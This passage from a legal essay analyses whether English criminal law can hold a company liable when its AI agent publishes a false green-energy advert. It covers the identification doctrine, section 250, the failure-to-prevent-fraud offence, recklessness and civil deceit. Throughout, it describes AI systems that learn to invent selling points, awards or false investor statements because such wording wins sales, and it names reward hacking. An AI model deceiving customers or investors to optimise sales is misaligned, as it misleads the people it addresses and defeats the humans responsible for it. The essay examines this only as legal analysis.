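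Davis acknowledged the common criticism that this approach lets large companies off more easily than small ones. He answered that a large company has to delegate, that nobody had found fault with Barclays' governance, and that criminal law is about culpability, whereas civil law is largely about compensation. The result is still uncomfortable, because each additional layer of approval reduces the number of people whose guilt can become the company's. A higher court could take a different view, since this was a single High Court judge's decision on an application to restart a prosecution, but he was following Court of Appeal decisions that bound him.

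### Applying the test to the detergent advert

To convict a company under the identification doctrine, a prosecutor has to:

1. identify the human being whose guilt the case relies on
2. show that this person was the company's directing mind and will, at least for the function in question
3. show that the same person had the whole of the mental state that the offence requires.

For fraud by false representation, that means knowledge, dishonesty and intent together.

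In the no-warning version, the prosecutor has nobody to identify. The managing director's status would be hard to dispute, but he had never heard of the 100% claim and had no reason to think that the AI agent was inventing things, so a case based on him would fail on his mental state. A case based on anyone else at the company would fail for the same reason.

The size of the company makes no difference. Suppose one woman owned and ran a small detergent business and left an AI agent to write her adverts. She would be the company's directing mind, and because she would be innocent of fraud, the company would be too. The complaint that *Tesco* favours large companies is fair, but the result in the no-warning version would be the same however far a court widened the class of people who count as the company.

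In the split-knowledge version, the prosecutor can name an engineer who happens to know the energy figures and a colleague who has read the adverts, but both look far too junior. Clement ran a shop with a staff of about 60 and Steer ran the technical side of a mill, and neither counted as the company. The engineer and the colleague have a weaker claim to that status than Clement or Steer did.

Promoting the engineer and the marketing director to the board would make them senior enough for the doctrine, but neither would have the knowledge that fraud requires, let alone the dishonesty. The engineer would know that the plant ran on 40% renewable energy but not that the company was claiming anything else. The marketing director would know about the claim but not that it was false.

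The *Barclays* judgment makes it difficult to combine what each of them knows. Davis held that what the chief executive and finance director knew, but had not told the board, did not count as the board's knowledge for these purposes. If one director's private knowledge does not become the board's, a court could hardly combine the private knowledge of two. Davis accepted that a committee can be a company's directing mind, but it would need the necessary knowledge as a committee. The engineer would have to mention the 40% figure at a meeting that was also discussing the adverts, and then at least one person would know the truth. Some American courts have been more willing to combine employees' knowledge, but that would establish only knowledge, and a fraud prosecutor would still have to prove dishonesty.

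### Could the AI agent be the board's delegate?

Instead of looking for a guilty employee, a prosecutor might argue that the AI agent was itself the directing mind. Lord Reid's speech in *Tesco* offers some support for this. He said the board may delegate part of its management to somebody with full discretion to act independently of the board's instructions, and that the delegate acts as the company within the scope of that delegation.

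The detergent company seems to have done something very similar. It let an AI agent publish its advertising without review or approval. Clement had a branch inspector in his shop every week, Steer had a chain of managers above him, and the Barclays officers needed a committee's approval. If autonomy were the only test, the agent would be a better candidate than any of them.

This argument would not necessarily fail just because the board had never passed a resolution about the AI agent. In *El Ajou v Dollar Land Holdings* (1994), a civil case that Davis discussed at length, the court treated a chairman as the company's directing mind for one set of transactions because the board had in practice left them entirely to him.

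The company would have a better reply if it could show that it had kept control of the AI agent. Its power to switch the agent off proves little, since a board can always dismiss a human delegate too. Davis distinguished between a board that withdraws a delegate's authority and one that uses a power it never gave away. The tuning may help the company more, because the marketing department set the agent to favour adverts that sold well, which is something like the general directions that Tesco's shop managers had to follow. Whether a court accepted that comparison might depend on how closely the department supervised the tuning.

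The argument's more basic weakness is that the delegate has to be a person. Lord Reid started from the premise that a company has no mind and must act "through living persons". Lord Diplock asked which "natural persons" the law should treat as the company. Davis observed that a company's intentions can come only from its human officers and agents.

The doctrine attributes to a company the state of mind of somebody who has one in the eyes of the law. An AI system cannot commit an offence, so it has no guilty mind to attribute. A prosecutor could argue that the question remains open because none of these judges was thinking about software, but their reasoning does not depend on the particular words they used. Even if a court accepted the AI agent as the board's delegate, the prosecutor would still have to prove that the delegate was dishonest, and English law offers no way to prove that a program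 was dishonest.

In most companies the delegation would also lead back to a person. A board usually puts a marketing director in charge of advertising, and she decides to use the software. If she had full discretion over the adverts, she would be the delegate, and her state of mind would be the company's for that purpose. In the no-warning version, she is innocent too.

A separate and older rule, the delegation rule, comes from cases about pubs and cafés. In *Allen v Whitehead* (1931), the keeper of a refreshment house knew nothing about prostitutes meeting there, but he was guilty of knowingly allowing it because he had left a manager in charge. The rule makes one person answer for another's knowledge and applies to individuals as well as companies. The prosecution tried to use it in *St Regis*, but the Court of Appeal thought it unlikely to spread beyond licensing and said that Steer's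 position was "miles away" from that of a pub manager. The rule would not help much with an AI agent, since it depends on a manager who knows what is going on.

### Could a court make a special rule?

The other argument for reaching the AI agent comes from *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995). Two senior employees of Meridian, an investment company, secretly bought a large stake in another company in Meridian's name. Neither of them was on the board. New Zealand law required a company to notify the regulator once it knew it held more than a certain proportion of the shares, but the two men deliberately gave no notice. Meridian argued that it could not have known about the stake because its board did not know.

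The case reached the Privy Council, a court in London that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, and Meridian lost. Lord Hoffmann explained that a company's constitution usually settles what counts as its act. For example, a board decision is a decision of the company. The ordinary law of agency and employers' liability extends this to the acts of employees. Criminal statutes generally exclude that extension, because they punish defendants only for their own conduct and state of mind. But if a statute plainly applies to companies, and looking only at the board would defeat its purpose, a court must "fashion a special rule of attribution" for it. The court interprets the statute to decide whose act, knowledge or state of mind the legislature meant to count as the company's. Under the New Zealand law, it was enough that the people with authority to buy the shares knew about the purchase.

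A prosecutor could use the same reasoning against the detergent company. Laws against misleading advertising apply to companies. If companies can leave their advertising to software that no human supervises, a rule that requires a guilty human mind will often defeat those laws. A court should therefore count the information available to whatever wrote the advert, which in some cases would include the true figure.

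*Meridian* does not support the last step. Lord Hoffmann was deciding whose knowledge should count as the company's, in a case where two people knew everything and the only doubt was whether they were senior enough. A special rule can lower the status a person needs for their knowledge to count, which might have made St Regis guilty, but it cannot create a guilty mind in the no-warning version, where nobody has one. In the split-knowledge version, it could allow a court to consider the engineer and the marketing employee, but each would still know only half of the truth.

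English criminal courts have also been reluctant to make special rules. The judge who ruled against St Regis before its trial relied on *Meridian* and thought that any narrower reading would "emasculate the legislation". The Court of Appeal agreed that he had asked the right question but rejected his answer. Some offences in the pollution regulations, such as breaching a permit, were strict liability, while others required knowledge or intent. Prosecutors could already prosecute the company for the strict liability offences, as its fourteen guilty pleas showed, so the court saw no need for a special rule to make the regulations work.

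The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also combines strict liability offences with one that requires knowledge or recklessness. A prosecutor who can already convict the detergent company of a misleading action will find it hard to argue that the Act fails without a special rule for the offence that requires knowledge or recklessness. The Fraud Act 2006 has no strict liability offence, but in *Barclays* Davis found nothing in that Act's policy or scheme to justify a special rule. The SFO had made the point only briefly, so a prosecutor with a fuller argument might do better.

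In *R v A Ltd*, which Davis followed, the Court of Appeal kept *Tesco* as the normal test but allowed for statutes that call for a broader approach. The House of Lords had taken such an approach to the Restrictive Trade Practices Act 1976 in *Ready Mixed Concrete*, where it held companies in contempt of court because their employees had fixed prices, even though they did so against express instructions and without the companies' knowledge. But in that case, as in *Meridian*, people knew what they were doing. Parliament could also specify by statute whose state of mind counts when a company uses an AI agent.

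Under that recklessness offence, failing to consider the standard of professional diligence is enough, so the company might be the one asking for a special rule. If a middle manager at the detergent company had considered the standard and honestly concluded that publishing without review was acceptable, the company would want her thinking to count as its own. The prosecutor could cite *Tesco* to argue that she was too junior, so the company itself had never considered the standard. A court might prefer a special rule to convicting the company only because the employee who considered the standard was too junior.

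## Do the UK's newer corporate crime laws remove the need for a guilty human?

A prosecution under the identification doctrine can fail because the guilty person is too junior, as in *St Regis*, or because nobody is guilty, as in the no-warning version of the detergent example. Parliament has passed two reforms that make it easier to convict a company when the guilty person is not a director. The senior manager rule makes a company guilty of offences that its senior managers commit. The offence of failure to prevent fraud can make a large company liable for a fraud by an employee of any rank. Neither reform helps a prosecutor who cannot show that any human committed an offence.

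### The senior manager rule

The rule began as section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which covered only the economic crimes listed in Schedule 12 to that Act. The list included fraud under the Fraud Act 2006 from 26 December 2023. On 29 June 2026, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced section 196 and extended the rule to every offence in UK law.

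Under section 250, if a senior manager "acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority commits an offence", the company "also commits the offence". A senior manager is "an individual who plays a significant role" either in deciding how to manage or organise the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities, or in actually managing or organising them.

In British statutes "individual" normally means a human being, while "person" can also mean a company. An AI agent that runs all of a company's advertising might well play a significant role in managing a substantial part of its activities, but it is not an individual. Interpreting the word to include software would not help a prosecutor either, because the senior manager must also commit an offence, which software cannot do.

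In the no-warning version, the managing director and the marketing director would both be senior managers, and advertising would fall within the marketing director's authority. But neither has committed fraud, so the company has not committed it through them. The result is the same if the company has put one manager in charge of the AI agent, as the law firm WilmerHale recommends for higher-risk uses in *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026). That manager may have to answer to the board for a false advert, but under section 250 the company is guilty through her only if she has committed a crime.

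The split-knowledge version fails too, even if both employees are senior managers. Singular words in British statutes normally include the plural, so a prosecutor could argue that "a senior manager" covers two managers who commit an offence together. People do commit fraud together when they share a dishonest plan, but the engineer and the marketing colleague had no plan, and neither was dishonest.

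The rule could matter more in the known-risk version, because the manager who knew that the system sometimes invents claims might be too junior to be the company's directing mind but senior enough for section 250. The prosecutor would still have to show that what she knew and did amounted to an offence.

### Authority and the missing defence

A company can be liable under section 250 even if it never authorised its managers to commit crimes. According to the government's notes on section 196, the act need only be of a type that the manager had authority to do, or that somebody in that position would ordinarily do. In the notes' example, a chief financial officer lies about the company's finances, and the company is liable because making statements about the finances is part of the job. The same reasoning would apply if a marketing director knowingly published a false green claim.

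Section 250 has no defence for a company that took reasonable steps to prevent the offence. If the offence itself has a defence, such as due diligence under the 2024 consumer Act, the company could presumably still rely on it, but fraud has no such defence. The section exempts some conduct that takes place entirely outside the UK.

The identification doctrine survives alongside the new rule. Section 250 repeals the senior manager provisions of the 2023 Act but does not mention the common law, and the law firm Ashfords, in *A new era of corporate criminal liability* (2026), describes the new rule as an additional tool for prosecutors. Prosecutors may still need the older doctrine occasionally, for example when a board leaves one small set of transactions entirely to one person. That person may be the company's directing mind for those transactions without managing a substantial part of its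 activities.

### Would *St Regis* come out differently?

The technical manager in *St Regis* had deliberately falsified pollution records, so the only question was whether he was senior enough. The old section 196 might not have changed the result, because it covered only economic crimes and the charge was environmental. The law firm Willkie lists environmental offences among those that section 250 now covers, so a prosecutor could use the senior manager rule on the same charge today.

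The Court of Appeal relied heavily on the layers of management above him. Those layers matter less now because, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, whether somebody is a senior manager depends on their actual influence over decisions, not their job title or formal reporting line. A chief executive who needs a committee's approval for a deal, as at Barclays, would almost certainly qualify.

The technical manager is a harder case. The test requires a significant role in managing a substantial part of the company's activities, and he ran the technical side of the smallest of five mills. The Law Commission, whose 2022 options paper led to the reform, thought the test would not usually cover the manager of a single store but would cover the senior management of each newspaper at a company that published only two. A paper mill is somewhere between these examples. The mill's managing director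 might well meet the test, but I think a court would probably still find that the technical manager did not.

### The argument over the senior manager rule

In *Corporate Criminal Liability Under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, the criminal law scholar Jeremy Horder criticised the rule when it was still clause 130 of the bill. Parliament enacted the main provision in almost the same words, so most of his objections still apply.

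Some objections concern the rule's breadth. Suppose the directors tell a senior manager to close a deal by one o'clock, and she can only get there in time by speeding. If she speeds, the company commits the offence too. Horder also imagines an already married manager who marries a business rival to cement ties between their firms. Read literally, the rule might make the company guilty of bigamy, even though a company cannot marry.

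Horder also objects to the test of "actual or apparent" authority. It comes from the law of agency, where it protects outsiders who sign a contract with someone who appears to have authority to act for the company. The company must honour the contract even if it had privately limited that person's powers. He sees no reason why an outsider's expectations should help decide whether a company has committed a crime.

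Horder's other main complaint is that the rule can give a company the wrong label. A doctor who is also the senior manager of a private practice might sexually assault patients during examinations. If a court found that he was acting within his authority, the company would be guilty of sexual assault, although he acted purely for himself. The company would not be guilty under the rule if a junior doctor did the same thing. Horder argues that this difference is arbitrary and wrongly suggests to victims that the assault matters less when a junior employee commits it.

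There are also arguments for the rule, some of which Horder sets out himself. Under the common law, the most powerful person in a company could commit a serious fraud without making the company guilty, if that person was not a director. Other countries, including Canada, already hold companies liable for crimes by senior officers below the board. Companies also claim some of the same protections as individuals in criminal trials, so it may be fair to expect them to accept the same duties. Horder finds this argument too simple, because a company's liability is always for something somebody else did, but he accepts that the rule can be justified for financial crimes.

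France widened its law in 2004 so that companies could be liable for any offence committed on their behalf. Horder cites French records showing 200 convictions of companies in 2000 and 5,000 in 2015, and presents the increase as a warning about how much companies may have to do to comply. A supporter of the wider law could reply that the earlier law had let a lot of corporate crime go unpunished.

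The bigamy and speeding examples have little bearing on a marketing director who lies in an advert, because advertising is the company's business. The missing defence is a better objection here. A board might have banned unverified green claims, trained its staff and checked the adverts every week. If the marketing director evaded all of this, the company would be guilty of the same fraud as one whose board had encouraged the lie. The difference would affect only the decision to prosecute and the size of the fine.

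Horder would prefer a general offence of failing to prevent crime, with a defence for companies that had adequate procedures. When someone committed the crime deliberately, the company would normally be liable only if that person meant to benefit the company. Parliament has already created a very similar offence for fraud.

### Failure to prevent fraud

Section 199 of the 2023 Act came into force on 1 September 2025. A company commits the offence if:

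- it is a large organisation, which means that in the previous financial year it met at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, total assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees
- a person associated with it, such as an employee, commits one of the listed fraud offences
- that person intends to benefit the company or, in some cases, its clients.

The company has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was not reasonable to expect it to have any. It only has to prove this on the balance of probabilities. The punishment is a fine.

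WilmerHale describes this as a strict liability offence, which is correct for the company. The prosecutor does not have to show that any director or senior manager knew about the fraud, or to attribute anybody's state of mind to the company. But the associated person must have committed a fraud, with the knowledge, dishonesty and intent that fraud requires.

Suppose a junior copywriter at the detergent company knew the true figure was 40% and wrote "100%" to meet a sales target. She is too junior to be a senior manager or the company's directing mind. Under section 199 the company could still be guilty, unless it proved it had reasonable procedures. It would not matter that she was mainly thinking of her own bonus. The Home Office's *Guidance to organisations on the offence of failure to prevent fraud* (2024) gives the example of a salesperson who mis-sells to earn more commission. The commission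 depends on the company making the sale, so a court can infer that the salesperson also intended to benefit the company.

The AI agent's training rewarded it for wording that sold more detergent, much as a commission rewards a salesperson. But a commission is evidence of what the salesperson wanted, while the agent's training does not show that any person wanted to profit from a lie.

### A false claim about timber and a false pollution record

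The Home Office's guidance gives the example of an investment fund provider that promotes a "sustainable" timber company, knowing that the company's environmental credentials are fabricated and that the timber comes from protected forest. The fraud is false representation, and the associated person is the member of staff who knowingly used the false information in the fund's brochures. The fund provider could be liable even if nobody invested.

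If an AI agent had written the brochure and copied the credentials from the timber company's website, the example would no longer work, because no member of the fund's staff would know that the credentials were false. Somebody at the timber company would know, but under the guidance, another company in the supply chain is not an associated person unless it provides services for or on behalf of the organisation. A detergent company whose AI agent copied a supplier's lie about renewable energy would be in a similar position. The supplier might be guilty of fraud, but if it only sold ingredients to the detergent company, section 199 would not make the detergent company liable for that fraud.

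Another example in the guidance closely resembles *St Regis*, though it does not name the case. The head of a company's technical department falsifies its discharge monitoring, and the company sends the false data to the Environment Agency to avoid financial penalties. The Home Office treats this as fraud by false representation, for which the company could be liable under section 199 whatever the department head's rank. If St Regis met the size test today, section 199 would probably be a prosecutor's best route to convicting the company over the false records.

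The environmental policy that helped the company in the Court of Appeal would probably not be enough on its own. Under section 199, the company would have to prove that its procedures as a whole were reasonable. The guidance calls for a risk assessment, training and monitoring, among other things. It also says it is not enough for senior management to tell staff not to commit fraud if middle managers ignore the message.

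### Is an AI agent an associated person?

A prosecutor might try to treat the AI agent itself as the employee or representative who committed the fraud. Under section 199(7), a person is associated with a company if "the person is an employee, agent or subsidiary undertaking" of it, or "otherwise performs services for or on behalf of the body".

An AI agent does much of what this describes, such as writing adverts and answering customers on the company's behalf. Under the guidance, "agent" typically includes anyone with authority to enter into contracts for the company, and some AI agents can place orders or agree sales. Under section 199(9), courts must also consider all the relevant circumstances, not merely the nature of the relationship, when deciding whether somebody performs services for a company. A prosecutor could argue that the work matters more than the status of whoever or whatever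 does it.

That argument does not fit the wording. Each of these categories describes a "person", and section 199(9) concerns whether "a particular person" performs services. That word almost certainly excludes software, as it does in the "another person" defence in the 2024 consumer Act, and the technical label "agent" does not make software an agent in law.

Even if a court accepted the AI agent as an associated person, the prosecutor would still need to show that it had committed a fraud offence while intending to benefit the company. An AI agent cannot commit any offence, so adding AI systems to the list of associated persons would not change the result unless Parliament also changed what the associate has to do.

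The firm that supplied the AI agent is a legal person, so it could be an associated person if it provides services *for or on behalf of* the detergent company. The guidance distinguishes this from providing services *to* a company, as an outside accountant does. A software firm that sells the detergent company an AI agent but doesn't run the adverts itself is probably in the same position as the accountant. A marketing agency that uses its own AI agent to run the company's campaign is more likely to count as an associated person.

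But an agency that is itself a company has no mind either, so a court would need a rule to attribute fraud to it, such as the identification doctrine or section 250. Each of these requires a guilty human. If nobody at the agency knew or suspected that the claim was false, a prosecutor would face the same problem with the agency as with the company that hired it.

### No fraud to prevent

The Home Office says there must be an underlying offence, which it calls the "base fraud". Prosecutors do not have to charge the person who committed it, but if nobody has been convicted of it, they must prove to the criminal standard that the associated person committed it.

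The prosecutor cannot do this in the no-warning version or the split-knowledge version, because nobody in either was dishonest. Section 199 makes a company liable for what one associated person did, and does not allow a prosecutor to combine what two innocent people knew to establish a fraud.

The company does not need the reasonable-procedures defence in these cases. It could have left the AI agent unsupervised and still be not guilty, because its procedures matter only once the prosecutor has proved a fraud. The Act defines prevention procedures as those designed to prevent "persons associated with the body" from committing fraud offences. Testing a language model for invented claims might be sensible, but it is not obviously such a procedure unless it also makes it harder for people to deceive. The guidance suggests that companies ask whether new technologies such as AI "open new opportunities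 for fraud", which also assumes that a person will take the opportunity.

Section 199 may be less strict than the identification doctrine about identifying the guilty person, because nothing in its wording requires the prosecutor to name the associated person. If the evidence proved that someone in marketing must have dishonestly inserted the 100% figure, a court might be able to convict the company without knowing who did it. The Court of Appeal required an identified individual in its decision after the Southall crash, but that case concerned a different kind of liability.

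An AI agent makes that sort of inference harder. The company can suggest that the software invented the sentence, and the prosecutor would have to rule this out beyond reasonable doubt. The agent's records might settle the question. WilmerHale says saved prompts give investigators a new source of evidence about dishonesty, and advises companies to keep drafts and approval records as well. A prompt telling the agent to claim 100% would be powerful evidence against whoever wrote it. Records showing only an instruction to write appealing adverts would support the company's account.

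### Prosecutions and settlements

It is too early to know how strictly the courts will read these laws. Section 250 applies only to offences committed since the end of June 2026, section 199 only to frauds since September 2025, and large fraud cases often take years to reach trial. The law firm Kingsley Napley reports that one official wanted to be the first to prosecute an organisation under the 2023 Act's new provisions. According to Law360's *The Top White-Collar Crime Cases In 2026* (2026), the Serious Fraud Office's prosecution of London Mining collapsed in the first half of 2026, but the office also secured its first deferred prosecution agreement in several years.

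In a deferred prosecution agreement, a prosecutor suspends the charges while the company meets agreed conditions, such as paying a penalty. These agreements are available for failure to prevent fraud in England and Wales. WilmerHale notes, from experience with the similar offence of failing to prevent bribery, that a company accepting in negotiations that the underlying crime took place is different from a prosecutor proving every element of it to a jury. A company might therefore pay a penalty for a fraud that no court has proved against any person. It would have little reason to do so if, as in the no-warning version, it could show that nobody had committed fraud.

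### The person who approves the text

WilmerHale also describes a case in which AI writes a false statement and section 199 probably does apply. A listed company uses AI to draft an announcement ahead of its half-year results. The draft states that a major project has become a profitable contract, although nobody has signed it yet. The finance director knows this but approves the announcement, hoping to raise the share price and assuming that he can blame the AI system if anybody questions it.

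The detergent example has no one like the finance director, who read the statement, knew that it was untrue and wanted the company to gain from it. WilmerHale says it would be "largely irrelevant" that the error began in the AI system. A finance director would almost certainly be a senior manager, so the company could also be guilty of the fraud itself under section 250, whatever procedures it had.

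Nobody at the detergent company approved the adverts. A company that has an employee review every advert may end up with someone who knows that a claim is false. Under the fraud laws alone, it could therefore be at greater risk of conviction than a company that publishes without review and may have no such person. The 2024 consumer Act gives companies a reason to review their adverts, because those that don't will struggle to prove due diligence. But to get a fraud conviction, a prosecutor would have to look more closely at the people who decided to let the AI agent publish unchecked.

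## Can the people who deployed the AI supply the guilty mind?

In the known-risk version of the detergent example, a manager may have been at fault even though nobody intended to deceive customers. She had seen the AI agent credit another product with an award that did not exist, and she let it keep publishing without review. That may have been reckless, and recklessness is enough for some offences.

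The ordinary meaning of recklessness in English criminal law comes from *R v G* (2003). Two boys, aged 11 and 12, lit newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a plastic bin and left. The fire spread to the building and did about £1 million of damage. The trial judge told the jury to ask whether the risk would have been obvious to an ordinary adult, and the jury convicted. The House of Lords quashed the convictions. It held that defendants are reckless only if they are actually aware of the risk and it is unreasonable to take it in the circumstances as they know them.

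A prosecutor would therefore have to prove that the detergent manager herself realised that the agent's adverts might be false, and that it was unreasonable to let it carry on. (The recklessness offence in the 2024 consumer Act is easier to prove, because failing to consider the standard of professional diligence is enough.)

### False statements to investors

The Law Commission discusses a similar case in its 2025 discussion paper. A company uses an autonomous AI system to manage all its communications with current and potential investors. The system learns that it wins more agreements when it makes false statements about the company's investment products. It writes and sends the messages without human input, and nobody checks them, so the employees do not know about the false statements.

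The offence in the example is section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, which carries up to ten years in prison. The prosecutor must prove two mental elements. First, the defendant must know that the statement is false or misleading in a material respect, or be reckless about whether it is. Second, the defendant must intend the statement to induce somebody to make or refrain from making certain investment decisions, or be reckless about whether it may do so. The Commission concentrates on the first element. The second looks easy to prove in its example, because a company that uses a system to win investors presumably intends its messages to persuade them.

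It thinks it may be hard to show that a company knew about a false statement in a message that nobody there had read.

Recklessness is a lower standard than knowledge, but the Commission thinks it may also be hard to prove. The company knew that the system was making statements but did not know about any particular statement. Because the system was autonomous and adaptive, the company might not have foreseen the risk, or might have thought it so unlikely that taking it seemed reasonable. A court would have to consider how the company had developed, trained and deployed the system. If the prosecutor could prove neither knowledge nor recklessness, nobody would be criminally liable, even though investors had signed agreements because of the false statements.

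The Commission makes these points tentatively, and it also cites the criminal law scholar Mark Dsouza, who thinks criminal law can already cope with AI, at least in the medium term. The Commission mentions no earlier warning in its example, so the example is closer to the no-warning version of the detergent example than to the known-risk version. If a manager at the investment company had seen the system invent a rate of return the month before and done nothing, the company could no longer say that the risk had occurred to nobody. It would have to rely on the other point, that nobody knew about the particular statement.

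A detergent advert would rarely come under section 89, which is limited to investment decisions. The section could apply if the same AI agent also answered prospective shareholders' questions and told them the company's factory ran on 100% renewable energy.

### Does the manager have to foresee this claim?

Section 89 requires the defendant to be reckless about whether the statement is false, and the company's lawyers could argue that the manager was not. She had never seen the renewable-energy claim, so she could hardly have formed a view about whether it was true. She knew only that the software sometimes generated false claims. The lawyers could compare her to the head of a large sales team, who knows that some members will exaggerate but is not therefore reckless about every sales call.

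The prosecutor could reply that a person can take the risk that a statement is false without having read it. If somebody tells a director that a few of the letters on her desk contain lies, and she signs them all without looking, she has taken that risk with each one.

An older case supports the prosecutor. In *R v Cunningham* (1957), a man tore a gas meter off a cellar wall to steal the money inside, and gas leaked into the house next door and partly asphyxiated a woman. The Court of Criminal Appeal quashed his conviction because the trial judge had misdirected the jury. It held that he was reckless only if he had foreseen that "the particular kind of harm" might occur. Under that test, the manager would not need to have foreseen the words "100% renewable energy" if she had foreseen false claims of the same kind.

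The prosecutor has the better argument, because on the company's view a manager could protect herself from a charge of recklessness by never reading the adverts. But a lot then depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of claim. An invented award and an invented energy figure are both false selling points, so the manager's experience of the first is good evidence that she foresaw something like the second. If she had only seen the agent give the wrong delivery date, the case against her would be much weaker.

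Almost everybody who uses a language model knows that it can be wrong. In *Ayinde* (2025), where lawyers had cited non-existent authorities, the High Court warned that tools such as ChatGPT can give coherent and plausible answers that are untrue. UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI "hallucinations" in legal research* (2026) reports a similar later case. If such general knowledge were enough, nearly every company that used a language model would be aware of the relevant risk, and the only remaining issue would be whether it was reasonable to take it. Public warnings are more useful as evidence of what a particular person knew. A jury may not believe a marketing manager who says in 2026 that it never crossed her mind that an AI agent might invent something, but the jury still has to be sure that she did think of it.

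A manager does not have to foresee how the false claim would come about. The Law Commission makes this point about negligence, using the example of a thoroughly tested household robot that injures a baby while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. The Commission says the harm may still be foreseeable, because a robot that moves around the same rooms as a baby might hurt it for some reason. Recklessness depends on what the defendant did foresee, rather than what a reasonable person would, but it should not require her to foresee the mechanism either. A manager who realised that the agent might invent selling points could not defend herself by saying that she had never heard of reward hacking.

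### Was the risk unreasonable?

A court has to decide whether the risk of publishing an inaccurate advert was unreasonable given what the manager knew. Awareness of the risk alone is not enough, because every business takes some risk of this kind.

El and Zou's small Llama model misrepresented the product about 2.28% of the time before any tuning. If the agent does so at that rate, the risk in any one advert is fairly low, but there is about a 90% chance that at least one advert in a batch of 100 is misleading. The manager made one decision, to let the agent publish without review, so a court should probably judge the risk across the whole campaign rather than advert by advert.

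She also had easy ways to reduce it. The company could have blocked any mention of awards or renewable energy that did not come from an approved list. It is hard to think of a good reason not to do this, apart from saving time.

In the known-risk version, she did nothing about the invented award. The answer could be different if she had reported it to the supplier, the supplier had changed the system, and a check of several hundred new adverts had found no more inventions. She might still have known that another one was possible, but it would be much harder to call her decision unreasonable.

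### The programmer's knowledge in *Quoine v B2C2*

Courts have rarely had to decide what a person must foresee about a computer's output. The Singapore Court of Appeal did so in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a contract dispute about cryptocurrency.

B2C2 used software to trade on an exchange run by Quoine. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed the software with a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether (another cryptocurrency), for times when the exchange had too few orders to work out a price. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which stopped placing new orders. As orders ran out, the exchange's systems wrongly registered that two customers could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the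 thirteen trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the two customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, that argument depends partly on whether the other party knew about the mistake or, in some cases, ought to have known. Nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked at what Boonen knew when he wrote the program. The software was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input, so its behaviour could only reflect what he had put into it.

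The majority also considered how much a programmer has to foresee. Two commentators had objected that nobody can know about a mistake that has not happened yet. Chief Justice Menon agreed that "programmers are not expected to be prophets", but held that it was enough to know about the type of mistake. The court would also have taken into account if Boonen had found out about the problem after he finished programming and let the software run in order to profit from it.

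To defeat the contracts, Quoine had to show that Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would accept the fallback price, and that he was trying to take advantage of that mistake. Quoine failed because Boonen did not know enough. He realised that somebody's error, perhaps his own, might be one reason for a trade at that price, but he thought such a trade unlikely and had not considered in detail how it might happen. His main purpose was to protect B2C2 if something unexpected occurred.

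The detergent manager did not know that much either, and she had not set a trap for anyone. But a prosecutor relying on recklessness would only need to show that she had something close to Boonen's awareness that an error was possible. The argument would then be about whether it was reasonable to take that risk.

A criminal court in England would not have to follow *Quoine*, and the comparison is imperfect because nobody programmed the detergent agent to claim 100% renewable energy, so examining its code would not reveal an author's intentions. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that could "be said to have a mind of its own". For the detergent company, it makes more sense to ask about the people who decided how the agent would run. The majority referred to "the person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer, and that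 description fits the manager better than an engineer at the firm that built the model.

Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had known about the trades as they happened. Boonen's email to Quoine the next morning was headed "Major Quoine database breakdown", so the answer was fairly clear. The majority called this inquiry "wholly artificial". It would be a poor test of guilt, whatever its merits in contract law, where it would let a court undo an absurd bargain. The manager might well have taken the advert down if she had read it, and a court cannot convict her for what she would have thought.

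### Deceit in the civil courts

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of lawyers that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on liability for AI harms. The statement covers private law, not crime, and Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that it does not bind the courts. But it discusses deceit, the civil wrong most like fraud. In deceit, the defendant makes a false statement without believing it and intends somebody else to believe it.

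According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), the taskforce thinks deceit by chatbot is possible, but only if somebody who built or used the system meant it to give the false answer or was reckless about its truth. That person must also have wanted others to believe the answer. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* describes the first requirement slightly differently, as "sufficient knowledge of the representation's parameters". On that wording, the person must have some idea of what the system will say but need not have read the exact sentence. The detergent manager knew that the agent promoted products and sometimes invented their merits. That knowledge might be enough.

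A prosecutor would need to be careful about borrowing from the law of deceit, where recklessness has a different meaning. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent if the person making it knows it is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true. The directors of a tram company had told investors that it had the right to use steam power, but they were not liable because they honestly believed it. Nobody at the detergent company believed the 100% claim, but only because nobody had thought about it. If that counted as a lack of honest belief, a company would commit deceit whenever its software published a false statement that nobody had read, even in the no-warning version. The taskforce's test seems to avoid this result by looking for intent or recklessness in the developer or user.

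Civil and criminal law also differ on whether the manager's fault becomes the company's. In civil law, an employer is usually liable for wrongs that employees commit at work, which is called vicarious liability. The taskforce concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool, because the tool is not a legal person, but that an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses it. If the manager was liable for deceit, customers could sue the company however junior she was, but a criminal court would also have to consider her seniority.

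Mishcon de Reya describes a situation in which the taskforce would not require fault in the use of AI. An organisation keeps some duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely, whoever or whatever does the work. If an AI system harms a patient, the hospital is likely to be liable even if using the system was not negligent. This rule can require an organisation to pay compensation, but it does not establish a guilty mind.

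The taskforce's approach to negligent statements is more useful to a prosecutor. Slaughter and May reports that the taskforce would look at the careless decisions that allowed the false output, such as those about design, testing and deployment, and not at the output itself. Similarly, if the detergent manager was reckless, it was in deciding to leave the agent unreviewed. The company might object that she decided this before the false claim existed, and that a guilty mind must exist at the time of the criminal act. But she kept running the agent for weeks, aware of the risk throughout, so she had the same state of mind when the advert appeared.

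### Deliberately not finding out

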